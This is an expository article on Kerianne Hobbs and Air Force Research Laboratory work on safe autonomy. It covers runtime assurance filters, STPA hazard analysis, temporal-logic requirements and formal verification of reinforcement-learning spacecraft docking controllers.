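# Kerianne Hobbs and the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on safe autonomous flight and spacecraft control

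## Who Kerianne Hobbs is, what ACT3 does, and the problem they worked on

Kerianne Hobbs is an aerospace engineer who works on the safety of autonomous aircraft and spacecraft. For several years she led safe-autonomy research in Autonomy Capability Team 3 (ACT3), a group within the US Air Force Research Laboratory. She has since moved to The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that does engineering research for US government space programmes. Most of her work is about the conditions under which an operator can let a neural network steer a satellite when it has learned to do so well in simulation but nobody can prove that it always will.

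The established procedures are of limited help. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that it serves its users. In the space industry, both practices grew up around rule-based software, whose steps are written by one programmer and can be read by another. Testers mostly confirm that the code runs properly on the flight computer, often using data recorded from an earlier simulation. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) explains why that is too little for an autonomous controller. Each command changes the vehicle's motion and therefore what the sensors report next, but a recording stays the same whatever the controller commands. Such a test cannot reveal an error that builds up over many cycles of commands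 and sensor readings.

The controllers that concern Hobbs are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A simulated satellite starts near its target. A neural network receives the observed state (position, velocity and so on) and outputs a command, such as a thrust. The simulator moves the satellite accordingly and returns a number, the reward, which is high for behaviour the designers want. After a batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network to earn more reward on the next batch. Training takes thousands to millions of simulated runs on a powerful computer on the ground. The finished network is usually small, with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each, and it typically no longer changes, so the same observation always produces the same command. The difficulty is that its behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights or more, which nobody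 can read as rules, and that a network trained in a simplified simulation may fail when it encounters sensor noise or a slow actuator that the simulation left out.

Nobody trusts these systems enough to allow the extensive testing needed to build that trust, a problem Hobbs and colleagues call the "trust gap". The gap is especially hard to close in orbit, where test flights are rare and a failed one can end a mission or scatter debris. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022). Flight testing alone could not show that a system meets this standard, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

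Formal verification is an alternative to counting hours. It is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. The proof covers every case in the model, including those no tester thought to try. Formal verification methods exist for neural networks, but so far they can handle only a few state variables and short time spans, which rules them out for most spacecraft control.

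### The F-16 rescue of May 2016

Early in her career, Hobbs had seen a different answer at work in a fighter aircraft with a human pilot. Her 2022 tutorial with colleagues opens with an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot was flying an F-16 over the Arizona desert, turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity and at over 400 knots (460 miles per hour). The strain drained the blood from the student's head, and the student passed out. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in a second aircraft radioed an order to recover as the student passed 12,500 feet, repeated it at 11,000 and shouted it at 9,000. A cockpit warning of "altitude, altitude" also sounded just above 11,000 feet, but the student was unconscious and could not respond to it or to the instructor.

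The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force had fitted to the jets in the autumn of 2014, took over at about the moment of the third call. It detected an imminent collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, the laboratory's public-affairs profile of Hobbs by Castrejon, credits the system with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft.

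Auto GCAS is an instance of runtime assurance (RTA). An RTA mechanism sits between the vehicle and the primary controller, which pursues the mission. It receives each command along with the vehicle's state, passes safe commands through unchanged, and changes or replaces unsafe ones. The primary controller in the F-16 was a person, but it can also be a neural network. RTA appeals to anyone facing the trust gap because engineers need to verify the safety mechanism but don't have to repeat the work each time someone retrains the network. The mechanism is also generally simpler than the primary controller, since it has no mission to perform.

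Hobbs and colleagues intend RTA to add to existing confidence in a controller, not to replace it. RTA's guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and it no longer holds if the real vehicle differs much from that model.

The analogy with the F-16 is also limited because Auto GCAS guards against only one hazard, the ground. A satellite near another satellite must avoid a collision, keep delicate sensors pointed away from the Sun and keep its battery charged, and a manoeuvre that removes one danger may create another. Hobbs told Castrejon that combining several safety systems was among the biggest challenges in the field. Much of her later research addresses this challenge, and the rescue in Arizona is not evidence that anyone had solved it.

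### From collision avoidance to ACT3

Hobbs studied aerospace engineering at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and astronautical engineering at the Air Force Institute of Technology. She began working on the laboratory's autonomy programmes in 2011. According to a University of Houston seminar notice (2022), she worked on F-16 collision avoidance from 2011 to 2014 and researched the verification of autonomous systems from 2012 to 2020. She was on the team that received the 2018 Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, for Auto GCAS. In 2020 she completed a doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology on safety requirements for collision avoidance systems and started a team to study the safety of air and space systems that use artificial intelligence. She told Castrejon that, after years of watching how engineers verify very complex systems, she saw one that used artificial intelligence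 as "pretty much the ultimate challenge".

That team became part of ACT3, which belongs to the laboratory's Sensors Directorate. Steven Rogers founded ACT3, and the mathematician Jared Culbertson helped launch it. Rogers's biography at the National Academies describes his earlier work on learning algorithms and computer detection of breast cancer. ACT3 was operating by April 2022, when the Houston notice listed Hobbs as its Safe Autonomy Lead. According to Zacharias (2024), in *Agility Matters*, government researchers in ACT3 work directly with universities and with large and small companies to change how the Air Force innovates in autonomous air and space vehicles. Reinforcement learning is one of ACT3's main techniques.

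The group wants to put autonomy into use quickly as well as safely, and these aims conflict. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, while a neural network flew dogfighting manoeuvres. The laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had brought the aircraft to that point in five years. Hobbs told Zacharias that she came away realising that traditional verification and validation "wasn't going to help us use this technology fast". The VISTA carries one possible solution, a form of RTA that holds the experimental controller to tighter limits on speed and other measures than the aircraft could physically withstand, and hands control to a human pilot if the aircraft exceeds them.

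Hobbs left the laboratory for The Aerospace Corporation between January 2025, when her overview of a satellite programme gave an Air Force address, and 20 May 2026, when the corporation named her among its own authors in its conference listing, *AEROSPACE SESSIONS AT 2026 ASCEND*. She now leads the corporation's research on space vehicle autonomy and trust. ACT3 continues, and Kyle Dunlap, who had run the RTA work on her team, holds her former post as Safe Autonomy and Space Lead. He and Hobbs still publish together.

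### The STARS programme

Hobbs directed the satellite programme, Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS). It ran for three years with funding from the laboratory's Seedlings for Disruptive Capabilities Program. Its stated mission was to rapidly advance autonomy for satellite servicing while addressing the reasons space operators distrust machine learning. When the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics chose Hobbs as an associate fellow in October 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory said the project team had 50 researchers across 10 sites.

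*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) sets out four objectives: train neural networks to control several satellites, develop RTA that averts hazards without abandoning the mission, design an interface through which a person could direct the satellites, and build a laboratory to test all of this together. The second objective goes beyond safe mode, the crude form of RTA that satellites already have. After a fault, a satellite in safe mode points its solar panels at the Sun, tries to contact the ground, and in effect stops work. The STARS team wanted corrections small enough for the satellite to keep working.

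The team intended a human operator to supervise the satellite without approving each action. Before and during a mission, the operator chooses among trained networks, some of which use less fuel while others are quicker, and sets the limits that RTA enforces. If the result is still unacceptable, the operator can override the network with scripted commands. The mission was hypothetical, and the team evaluated its work in simulation, on laboratory drones that flew like satellites, and on spacecraft processors. It left studies of the interface with real operators for later, so for that third objective the programme produced a prototype but did not establish whether it works.

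Much of the research came from outside ACT3. At Georgia Tech, Samuel Coogan and others worked on the theory of RTA, and the university's ASTROS laboratory tested a filter that kept a sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone of directions while a person with a joystick stood in for the unverified controller. Researchers at Stanford proved that a network docking in two dimensions would always reach its target from within a bounded region and would never arrive too fast. Hobbs and colleagues take this result as a sign of how simple a system must be for such proofs to succeed. David Copp of the University of California, Irvine, worked with the team on using reinforcement learning to plan three-dimensional docking trajectories. Manoranjan Majji of Texas A&M University contributed to the inspection controllers and to RTA under disturbances. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier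 Functions* (2025), by van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, including Hobbs, Majji and Coogan, continues the work on disturbances. Raul Santos, also of Texas A&M, was lead author of the paper behind an attitude controller that later flew in orbit. Dunlap came from the University of Cincinnati, where he wrote his master's thesis on RTA for intelligent controllers, and Arturo de la Barcena, a Houston graduate, led a study of small Crazyflie drones as cheap substitutes for satellites. The University of Dayton Research Institute supplies engineers to ACT3, including Nathaniel Hamilton, who led the studies of how RTA affects training. Within the Air Force, Joseph Lyons of the 711th Human Performance Wing contributed research on trust in machines, and the Space Vehicles Directorate in New Mexico provided the drone laboratory and the processors.

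### Docking, inspection and the equations of relative motion

Nearly all of this research concerns two tasks, docking and inspection. Both involve a chief, the satellite being approached or inspected, and one or more deputies, the satellites that manoeuvre around it. In docking, the deputy must reach the chief while obeying a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. In inspection, deputies travel around the chief until they have seen the points on its surface, and a point counts as seen only if it is sunlit and in a deputy's line of sight. The team began with docking in two dimensions and worked up to inspection by several deputies, each of which can turn as well as move. Such manoeuvres have failed in practice. In 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft, sent to meet another satellite without human help, ran into it after a series of faults.

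Positions are measured from the chief, in a moving coordinate system called Hill's frame. The x axis points from the centre of the Earth outward through the chief, the y axis points the way the chief is travelling, and the z axis is perpendicular to the plane of its orbit. If the chief's orbit is circular and the deputy is close by compared with the size of that orbit, the deputy's motion follows the linearised Clohessy–Wiltshire equations:

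ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + u₁

ÿ = −2nẋ + u₂

z̈ = −n²z + u₃

One dot marks a velocity and two dots an acceleration. u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the accelerations from the deputy's thrusters along the three axes. n is the chief's angular rate around the Earth, roughly 0.001 radians per second in low orbit.

The motion these equations describe is counterintuitive. A deputy that starts 100 metres above the chief, at rest relative to it and with its thrusters off, drifts about 3.8 kilometres behind after one orbit. If it starts instead with a backward speed of 2nx, here about 0.2 metres per second, it circles the chief in a closed ellipse without using any fuel. A good controller uses such free motion rather than spending fuel to counteract it.

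These equations suit training well because solving them takes very little computation, and a network may need millions of practice runs. They leave out the slight flattening of the Earth, drag from the upper atmosphere and all the imperfections of real thrusters and sensors.

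## Writing safety requirements from hazards and checking them formally

The Clohessy–Wiltshire equations predict where a deputy will drift, but not whether the drift is dangerous. Engineers have to define which drifts are dangerous, first in English and then in a form precise enough for a computer to check. Hobbs wrote her 2020 dissertation on how to do this for automatic collision avoidance, and in 2021 Hobbs, Collins and Feron applied the same risk-based method to satellites that manoeuvre automatically.

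The method starts from losses that the people responsible for a mission would not accept, such as a wrecked satellite. The analyst then lists hazards, which are conditions that can lead to a loss in unfavourable circumstances. A deputy that has come too close to the chief is a hazard, even if the two never collide. Designers work on hazards because they can control the distance between two satellites, but not everything that might happen once that distance is too small. Each hazard then leads to a constraint on the vehicle, in this case a minimum distance that the deputy must keep from the chief. In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues list collisions, running out of fuel, structural damage, thermal problems and loss of control among the things a spacecraft must avoid.

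### Have Leash, a flight test on paper

The most detailed public example of such an analysis is *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), which examined a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", before anyone had designed the system. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation behind a lead aircraft with a human pilot. RTA would prevent a collision and keep the wingman inside the test range. The wingman, either the X-62A VISTA or a Learjet with similar automatic limits, would carry a safety pilot.

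The team used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Older methods concentrate on parts that break, while STPA also covers accidents in which all the parts work as designed but interact badly, or in which a person makes a poor decision.

The analysis begins with five losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. Six hazards can lead to these losses. The aircraft may come too close to another aircraft or to terrain, go out of control, leave its allowed airspace, manoeuvre too violently, lose its data, or fail to carry out the planned operations. Each hazard has a matching constraint, which mostly restates it as a prohibition.

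The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom and what information comes back. The Have Leash diagram has nine links among the ground station, the lead, the wingman and other aircraft, and 17 more inside the wingman. The neural network sends its desired pitch, roll, speed and yaw to the RTA, which passes a safe version to a control selector. This switch sends the aircraft either that command or the safety pilot's.

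The analyst takes each link and considers what would happen if the signal came in the wrong circumstances, failed to come when needed, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or too short a time. If the result would be a hazard, the analyst records an unsafe control action, works out how it could come about and writes a requirement to prevent it. One chain runs as follows:

| Step | Have Leash example |
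|---|---|
| Loss | Someone dies, or an aircraft is destroyed |
| Hazard | An aircraft violates the minimum separation from another |
| Constraint | The aircraft shall satisfy minimum separation requirements |
| Control action | The RTA sends a command to the control selector |
| Unsafe control action | The command arrives too late to keep the aircraft apart |
| Cause | The RTA and the control selector have fallen out of step |
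| Requirement | The two shall stay synchronised, for example by using the same clock |

The command could also be late because the RTA's calculation takes too long, so another rule requires the RTA to finish within part of its allotted time.

The published tables cover eight of the 26 links and contain about 70 unsafe control actions and 86 numbered requirements. Of the requirements, 42 concern what the lead sends to the wingman, 16 concern the RTA's output, and only five concern the neural network's commands. Even a perfectly trained network could fly the wingman into the lead if it received the wrong position for the lead.

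The exercise also led the team to change the design. They found that it needed six more links, several of them to show the crew what the network and the selector were doing. They also realised that someone might switch the system on when the wingman was already too near the edge of the range to stay inside it, so the crew's interface has to check the wingman's starting position first.

Some rules did not fit the pattern of strict constraints. A wingman can cross the lead's jet wash quickly without much risk but should not stay there. The team listed four of these "soft" constraints, which are desirable but which nothing on board strictly enforces, and intended to use them in training the network. One says that within 500 feet of the lead the wingman should fly at or below the lead's altitude, so that the safety pilot can see the lead. The team's formula for it is:

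d < 500 → U_L > U_W

Here d is the horizontal distance in feet, U_L and U_W are the altitudes of the lead and the wingman, and the arrow means "implies". The formula rules out a wingman exactly level with the lead, which the English sentence allows. This difference hardly matters in flight, but any proof would apply to the formula rather than to the sentence.

Most of the 86 requirements have no formula. They call for a "reasonableness check" or an "appropriate contingency plan", and someone must decide what "reasonable" means before a computer can check such a requirement. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as work in progress and acknowledge that devising the contingency plans is a substantial task.

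### Past-time temporal logic

The altitude formula describes a single instant, whereas many safety rules depend on what has happened before. Temporal logic handles these by adding operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Past-time linear temporal logic, the version Hobbs used for spacecraft, treats a mission as a sequence of steps and refers only to the present and the past. It has four main operators:

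- Y p ("yesterday"): p was true at the previous step.
- O p ("once"): p is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- H p ("historically"): p is true now and was true at every earlier step.
- p S q ("since"): q was true at some step up to now, and p has been true at every step after it.

An onboard computer can evaluate such formulas as it runs because they don't depend on future states. H p is true at step k if p is true at step k and H p was true at step k − 1, so the computer needs to store only the previous true-or-false value of H p rather than the whole history.

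Take a requirement from the STARS programme, that the deputy shall not point sensitive sensors at the Sun. Let θ be the angle between the direction in which the sensor points and the direction of the Sun. With the 45-degree limit that Hobbs and colleagues later used for a small satellite in orbit, the requirement becomes:

H(θ ≥ 45°)

The English requirement doesn't specify how close to the Sun counts as "at" it, or whether the sensor may point there briefly. The formula specifies both, because a single step with θ below 45 degrees makes it false from then on. But it doesn't specify whether θ is the true angle or the satellite's estimate. If the estimate can be off by two degrees, a satellite that satisfies the formula on its own data may still have pointed the sensor too close to the Sun.

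The "since" operator is useful for rules that involve permission. Suppose, as an illustration, that a collision-avoidance system must not fire the thrusters during an authorised docking, because docking looks much like an impending collision. The rule would be:

H(avoid → ¬(¬cancel S authorise))

The symbol ¬ means "not". The part in the inner brackets is true when an operator has authorised docking and nobody has cancelled it since. Suppose a second rule requires the system always to fire when a collision is imminent, written H(imminent → avoid). Each rule is harmless alone, but if a collision becomes imminent during an authorised docking, no action satisfies both. A model checker, a program that searches the sequences of events that a model allows, can find this conflict and return the sequence that leads to it, but the engineers still have to decide which rule takes priority.

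### SpeAR and the small satellite

Hobbs was working with such checks by 2016, when she was publishing as Kerianne Gross. The laboratory and the aerospace company Rockwell Collins were developing SpeAR (Specification and Analysis of Requirements), a requirements language that is close to English but has an exact logical meaning. Hobbs was one of four contacts on a poster about the tool, *SpeAR Specification and Analysis of Requirements*.

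In SpeAR, the rule that a tank's pump must be on and its valve closed while the low-level sensor is off looks like this:

`while (low_sensor == #OFF) :: always (pump_state == #ON and valve_state == #CLOSED)`

The translation from English is manual. According to the notes in the public *SpeAR* code repository, the tool then converts the requirements into Lustre, a language for systems that run in regular steps, and analyses whether together they permit or prohibit particular behaviours. The developers wanted engineers to do this early because, according to the *SpeAR* abstract, a specification error found only during verification means repeating every stage of development.

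SpeAR has templates, called patterns, for common kinds of requirement to help with the translation. A 2016 Air Force Research Laboratory poster, *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems*, reports applying them to 90 per cent of the requirements for Auto GCAS, the system behind the F-16 rescue. That is good evidence that SpeAR could express the requirements of a real safety system, though not that the system met them. The poster does not list its authors, so Hobbs's share in the F-16 application is uncertain. Patterns for space missions have remained incomplete. When Etumi, Taylor and Farrell formalised requirements from past missions with a similar NASA tool, they had to add five patterns for requirements that no existing pattern matched (*Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, 2025).

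For her master's thesis, *Evaluation of Verification Approaches Applied to a Nonlinear Control System* (Gross, 2016), Hobbs wrote 13 hypothetical requirements for the attitude control of a 6U CubeSat, a satellite of six small cubic units that turns by spinning wheels inside it. She checked the requirements with SpeAR, the way the components fit together with AGREE, and the simulation model of the controller with Simulink Design Verifier. By her account, nobody had previously used the three tools together in this way on a nonlinear control system.

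The design was an early form of RTA for spacecraft. A decision module checks the output of an unverified controller and switches to a verified backup if it predicts that the output will break a limit within the next time step. The backup is a conventional controller that responds to the pointing error, the error's accumulated total over time and its rate of change.

Checking everything at once was impractical because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of components. Hobbs therefore first analysed the backup alone to show that its commands stayed within their limits, then assumed this when analysing the decision module. Without that assumption, the model checker could have reported a failure caused by a command the backup would never send.

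The accompanying conference paper, *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control* (Gross, Clark and colleagues, 2016), proves that the outputs of the backup, the decision module and the complete RTA system never violate a set of safety properties describing the actuators' limits. The proof rules out commands beyond those limits, but it does not show that the satellite points where it should. Hobbs examined performance in simulation, using 257 test points that covered different starting and final states. She used a simple velocity ramp in place of the unverified controller and left the intelligent controller for later work.

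Her model also simplifies time by assuming that all computation and communication within a step is instantaneous, and SpeAR does not support precise descriptions of timing. Because no command in the model is ever late, this kind of analysis would miss hazards like the late RTA command in Have Leash.

### General requirements for spacecraft

By 2021, engineers had demonstrated several RTA systems but had designed and verified each one separately. *Formal Specification And Analysis Of Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Run Time Assurance Requirements* (Hobbs, Davis and colleagues, 2021) sets out general requirements for a conceptual spacecraft operating close to others. It contains the first general RTA architecture for spacecraft to be both specified formally and analysed. Lucas Wagner, one of SpeAR's developers, was a co-author.

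Besides the manoeuvre that avoids a collision, the requirements cover a fault monitor, an interlock monitor and a human-machine interface. The fault monitor checks for failures that would make the RTA unreliable. The interlock monitor holds back an automatic manoeuvre when it would be inappropriate, as in the docking illustration above. An operator supervises the system through the human-machine interface. Hobbs and colleagues explain in their overview of STARS that the initial architecture had rules for moving between operating modes, and that the team wrote its constraints in past-time temporal logic so that it could verify them.

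STARS took its safety constraints from this risk-based analysis. The overview's introduction gives 14 constraints, but the text lists 11. Five concern the deputy's movement: it must not collide with the chief or another deputy, must slow down as it approaches, must not stray too far, must not move too fast along any axis, and must stay on a path that would remain free of collisions for an extended period if its thrusters failed. Four concern its orientation: it must keep sensitive sensors pointed away from the Sun, must point so that it can communicate with the ground, must point so that it can generate power, and must not turn too fast. The other two limit component temperatures and total fuel use.

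The intent of these constraints stayed mostly the same throughout the programme, but their formal definitions varied with the task and the type of RTA. For example, "slow down as it approaches" can be written as a speed limit that falls either steadily or in stages as the distance shrinks, and a proof about one formula does not apply to the other. Anyone who reuses a STARS result therefore needs the exact formula as well as the name of the constraint.

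### Hazards that nobody listed

A model checker can show that a set of requirements is free of contradictions or that a design satisfies them, but not that the set is complete. Rozier (2016) describes formal methods as subject to "garbage in, garbage out" and considers specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous aerospace systems.

The hazards in Have Leash came from people's knowledge of earlier systems. Three came from previous studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, and the one about violent manoeuvres came from an Auto GCAS rule that a rescue must not itself harm the pilot or the aircraft. The team added the two about lost data and unfinished operations because the purpose of the test was to gather data. Interviews produced a further 14 scenarios, including satellite-navigation dropouts and a malicious takeover, and the team sometimes struggled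 to decide whether an item was a hazard or a cause of one. STPA makes the search for hazards more systematic, but it cannot guarantee that all of them have been found.

Have Leash also relies on assumptions that narrow the search. The flights take place by day, in good weather, with no hostile aircraft. The analysis assumes that the human pilots or the ground crew will notice anything unforeseen, and that the pilots will then take over. It also relies on the safety pilot to handle several hazards that the RTA does not cover, including jet wash. A satellite has no pilot on board, so a similar analysis for docking has to assign each of these duties to the software or to an operator on the ground, who may be out of contact when the hazard arises.

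## Keeping a vehicle inside its safety limits during flight

Engineers can try to prove before launch that a neural network will always meet its requirements, or they can skip the proof and filter the network's commands in flight. Hobbs has worked on both approaches. A proof can cover more because it can show that a satellite will reach its goal as well as stay out of danger.

### Proving a docking network safe in advance

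The best-developed example is a two-dimensional docking problem that Hobbs and Dunlap helped devise as a benchmark. A 12 kg deputy spacecraft, whose thrusters produce up to 1 newton (N) along each axis, must come within half a metre of the chief spacecraft. The deputy's speed in metres per second must never exceed 0.2 plus 2n times its distance from the chief in metres, where n is the chief's angular rate, here 0.001027 radians per second.

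Ordinary training does not reliably produce a network that keeps to this limit. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, simulated 4,000 approaches with each of several trained networks. Every network except the smallest docked in at least 99 per cent of runs, but the share of runs that stayed within the speed limit ranged from 5 to 100 per cent, with no clear relation to network size. A network that kept to the limit in every simulated run could still break it on an approach that was not simulated.

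In the companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Newell and colleagues, including Hobbs, tried k-induction, which looks k steps ahead from an arbitrary state so that one result covers flights of any length. They first applied it to the benchmark's original network, which had two hidden layers of 256 nodes. Verification was slow and found counterexamples in many regions. In one counterexample, the deputy started about 0.7 metres from the chief and moved steadily away before turning back.

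The team therefore trained a new network that would be easier to verify. It had only 20 nodes per layer, and its reward depended on the sum of the deputy's distances along the two axes, which is simpler to analyse than the straight-line distance. The team then proved that, after some number of steps, either this sum or the sum of the deputy's speeds along the two axes would have fallen by at least a small fixed amount. The proof covered all positions within 25 metres of the chief along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis. It divided these states into 71 regions and needed between 1 and 12 steps in each. Since speed cannot fall below zero, the deputy must eventually start moving towards the chief. It might still turn away again before arriving, and the team left ruling this out to future work.

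The complete result came from the other paper, which used certificates. A certificate is a second neural network that gives each state a number, V. The proof requires two thresholds, β and a higher one, α, and a small positive amount, ε, such that:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- Whenever V is at most β and the deputy has not yet docked, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

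V has a lower limit and cannot keep falling, so the deputy must eventually dock. On the way, V never rises above β, so the deputy never enters an unsafe state. A verification program searches all the states in the region for violations, and any counterexample it finds is used in further training. A single certificate worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the chief along each axis. A chain of five certificates, each with its own controller, extended this to 11 metres, and the fastest run took about 5.7 hours.

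The benchmark starts the deputy up to 150 metres away. It has only four state variables, while a satellite that moves and turns in three dimensions has at least twelve. The direct way to verify behaviour over time is to analyse one copy of the network for each step, but docking took 50 steps or more on average, too many for current verifiers. Certificates avoid the copies, but someone has to find a valid one, and a new one if the controller changes. In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues still call formal verification of neural networks impractical for complex spacecraft control.

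### Obeying a limit now and being able to obey it later

RTA needs to know which states are safe, though it does not need to analyse the network. Checking whether the vehicle is breaking a rule now is not enough. In their 2022 tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

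They call the states that obey every constraint at a given moment the constraint set. The safe set is a part of the constraint set that the vehicle, under a suitable controller, never has to leave:

if x(t₀) is in the safe set, then x(t) is in the safe set for all t ≥ t₀

Here x is the vehicle's state and t is time. The size of the safe set depends on what the vehicle can do. A deputy with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v. For the benchmark deputy, a is 1/12 metres per second squared, so stopping from 0.4 metres per second takes 0.96 metres. If it is moving at that speed toward an obstacle half a metre away, it is in the constraint set but outside the safe set.

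### Two ways to correct a command

A switching filter predicts the next state under the command from the primary controller, u_des, and sends the vehicle an actual command, u_act:

u_act = u_des if the next state is in the safe set; otherwise u_act = u_b

The command u_b comes from a backup controller. In the F-16's Auto GCAS, the backup is always the same roll and pull-up. Engineers can verify this manoeuvre in advance and pilots can easily understand it, but it is abrupt. A filter that returns control as soon as the danger passes may also switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out actuators. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

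An active set invariance filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe:

u_act = the allowed u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to a barrier condition for each constraint

To derive the barrier condition, let h(x) be a function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The vehicle can leave the set only by crossing the boundary, so it stays inside if h never decreases when h = 0. The rate of change of h, written ḣ, depends on the command because the command affects how the state changes. A filter that applied this rule only at the boundary would have no time to act, since the boundary has no thickness. The usual condition therefore applies everywhere in the safe set and becomes stricter as the boundary approaches:

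ḣ + γh ≥ 0

The positive number γ is the barrier gain. (The general form replaces γh with any function of h that is zero at zero and strictly increasing.) Under this condition h can shrink no faster than e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative. For the vehicle models in the tutorial, the condition is linear in the command, and finding the closest safe command is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem. For the guarantee to hold, there must also always be a command within the thrusters' limits that satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues say the main difficulty with this method is finding a large safe set for which such a command always exists.

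### An approach at 0.40 metres per second

As an illustration, take a deputy moving straight towards the chief and ignore the orbital terms. The mass, thrust and speed limit are those of the docking benchmark, while the barrier gain of 0.05 per second is an arbitrary choice. With d for the distance, v for the closing speed and u for the force towards the chief:

h = 0.2 + 0.002054d − v

At 100 metres the limit is 0.4054 metres per second. The deputy is closing at 0.40, so h is 0.0054. The network commands a full 1 N push towards the chief, which would break the limit in less than a tenth of a second.

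The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed grows at rate u/12, so the barrier condition becomes:

−0.002054 × 0.40 − u/12 + 0.05 × 0.0054 ≥ 0

This gives u ≤ −0.0066 N, so the allowed command closest to the desired push is about 0.0066 N of braking. A switching filter that checked one second ahead would also reject the push, but if its backup were full braking, it would apply 1 N, about 150 times as much.

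The gain determines how early the filter intervenes. With a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the filter would still allow a push of about 0.023 N, and the deputy would do more of its braking closer to the limit.

The orbital terms matter at this scale. If the deputy approached from directly above the chief, the term 3n²x in the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations would slow it by about 0.0003 metres per second squared, more than half the braking the filter commands here. A real filter would include this term and brake less.

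### Computing the safe set before flight or during it

Both filters come in explicit and implicit versions. In an explicit version, engineers work out a formula for the safe set before flight, and the onboard computer only has to evaluate it. For complicated vehicles, this formula may be impossible to find or may cover much less than the true safe set.

An implicit filter simulates the backup controller from the state being checked. The state is safe if the simulated path obeys every constraint and ends in a backup set, a small group of states already known to be safe. For satellites, the closed ellipses that a satellite can follow around the chief without using fuel make a good backup set. Implicit filters adapt more easily when the surroundings or the vehicle model change, but their forecasts become less reliable as the simulated path gets longer.

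| Design | Needed before flight | Work on board |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Safe set, backup controller | Check the next state; pass the command or switch |
| Implicit switching | Backup set, backup controller | Simulate the backup from the next state; pass the command or switch |
| Explicit active set invariance | Safe set | Find the closest command that meets the barrier condition |
| Implicit active set invariance | Backup set, backup controller | Simulate the backup; find the closest command that keeps its path safe |

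Hobbs and colleagues tested all four filter designs on a simulated vehicle heading for a wall. The vehicle started at rest 1.75 units away, its primary controller always commanded full acceleration, and the filter acted ten times a second. The vehicle could brake as hard as it could accelerate, so it had to start full braking by the halfway point. All four designs let the vehicle use similar regions. The two switching filters behaved almost identically, changing abruptly from full acceleration to full braking. The two active set invariance filters intervened more gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further from the limit. The problem has one dimension and no sensor error, so it illustrates how the designs behave but can't be used to rank them for docking. The STARS team separately compared them on docking, with both conventional and trained primary controllers.

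### Many constraints at once

A satellite near another satellite must satisfy many constraints at once, which Auto GCAS did not have to do. One approach is to give each hazard its own monitor and backup controller, and to deal with the most urgent hazard first. This makes each part easier to verify, but responding to one hazard may break another limit, as when an aircraft pulls up to avoid the ground and leaves its permitted airspace.

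An active set invariance filter can instead include all the barrier conditions in one optimisation. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues did this in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) for a simulated 6U CubeSat with an antenna, an inspection sensor and a solar panel, each on a different face. The satellite had to satisfy constraints on pointing, power, temperature and turning rate at the same time, while avoiding structural damage and unnecessary wear on its reaction wheels.

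Commands affect some of these constraints only indirectly. A reaction wheel's torque changes how fast the satellite is turning, which changes the angle of the solar panel, which changes how fast the battery charges. The first derivative of the battery's charge therefore does not contain the command, so the ordinary barrier condition cannot restrict the command. A high-order barrier function solves this by differentiating repeatedly until the command appears, adding a margin term like γh at each stage.

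Sometimes no command can satisfy every constraint. McQuinn and colleagues handle this with slack variables, which allow violations of the less important constraints but penalise them heavily, for example by 10¹² times the square of the shortfall. The optimiser then uses the slack only if it would otherwise find no solution. At least one constraint has no slack. The filter discourages violations of the others but no longer guarantees against them, so choosing which constraints get slack is a safety decision. Hobbs co-authored the study, which tested the filter in randomised simulations with an arbitrary primary controller. The team left a controller that inspects another satellite to later work.

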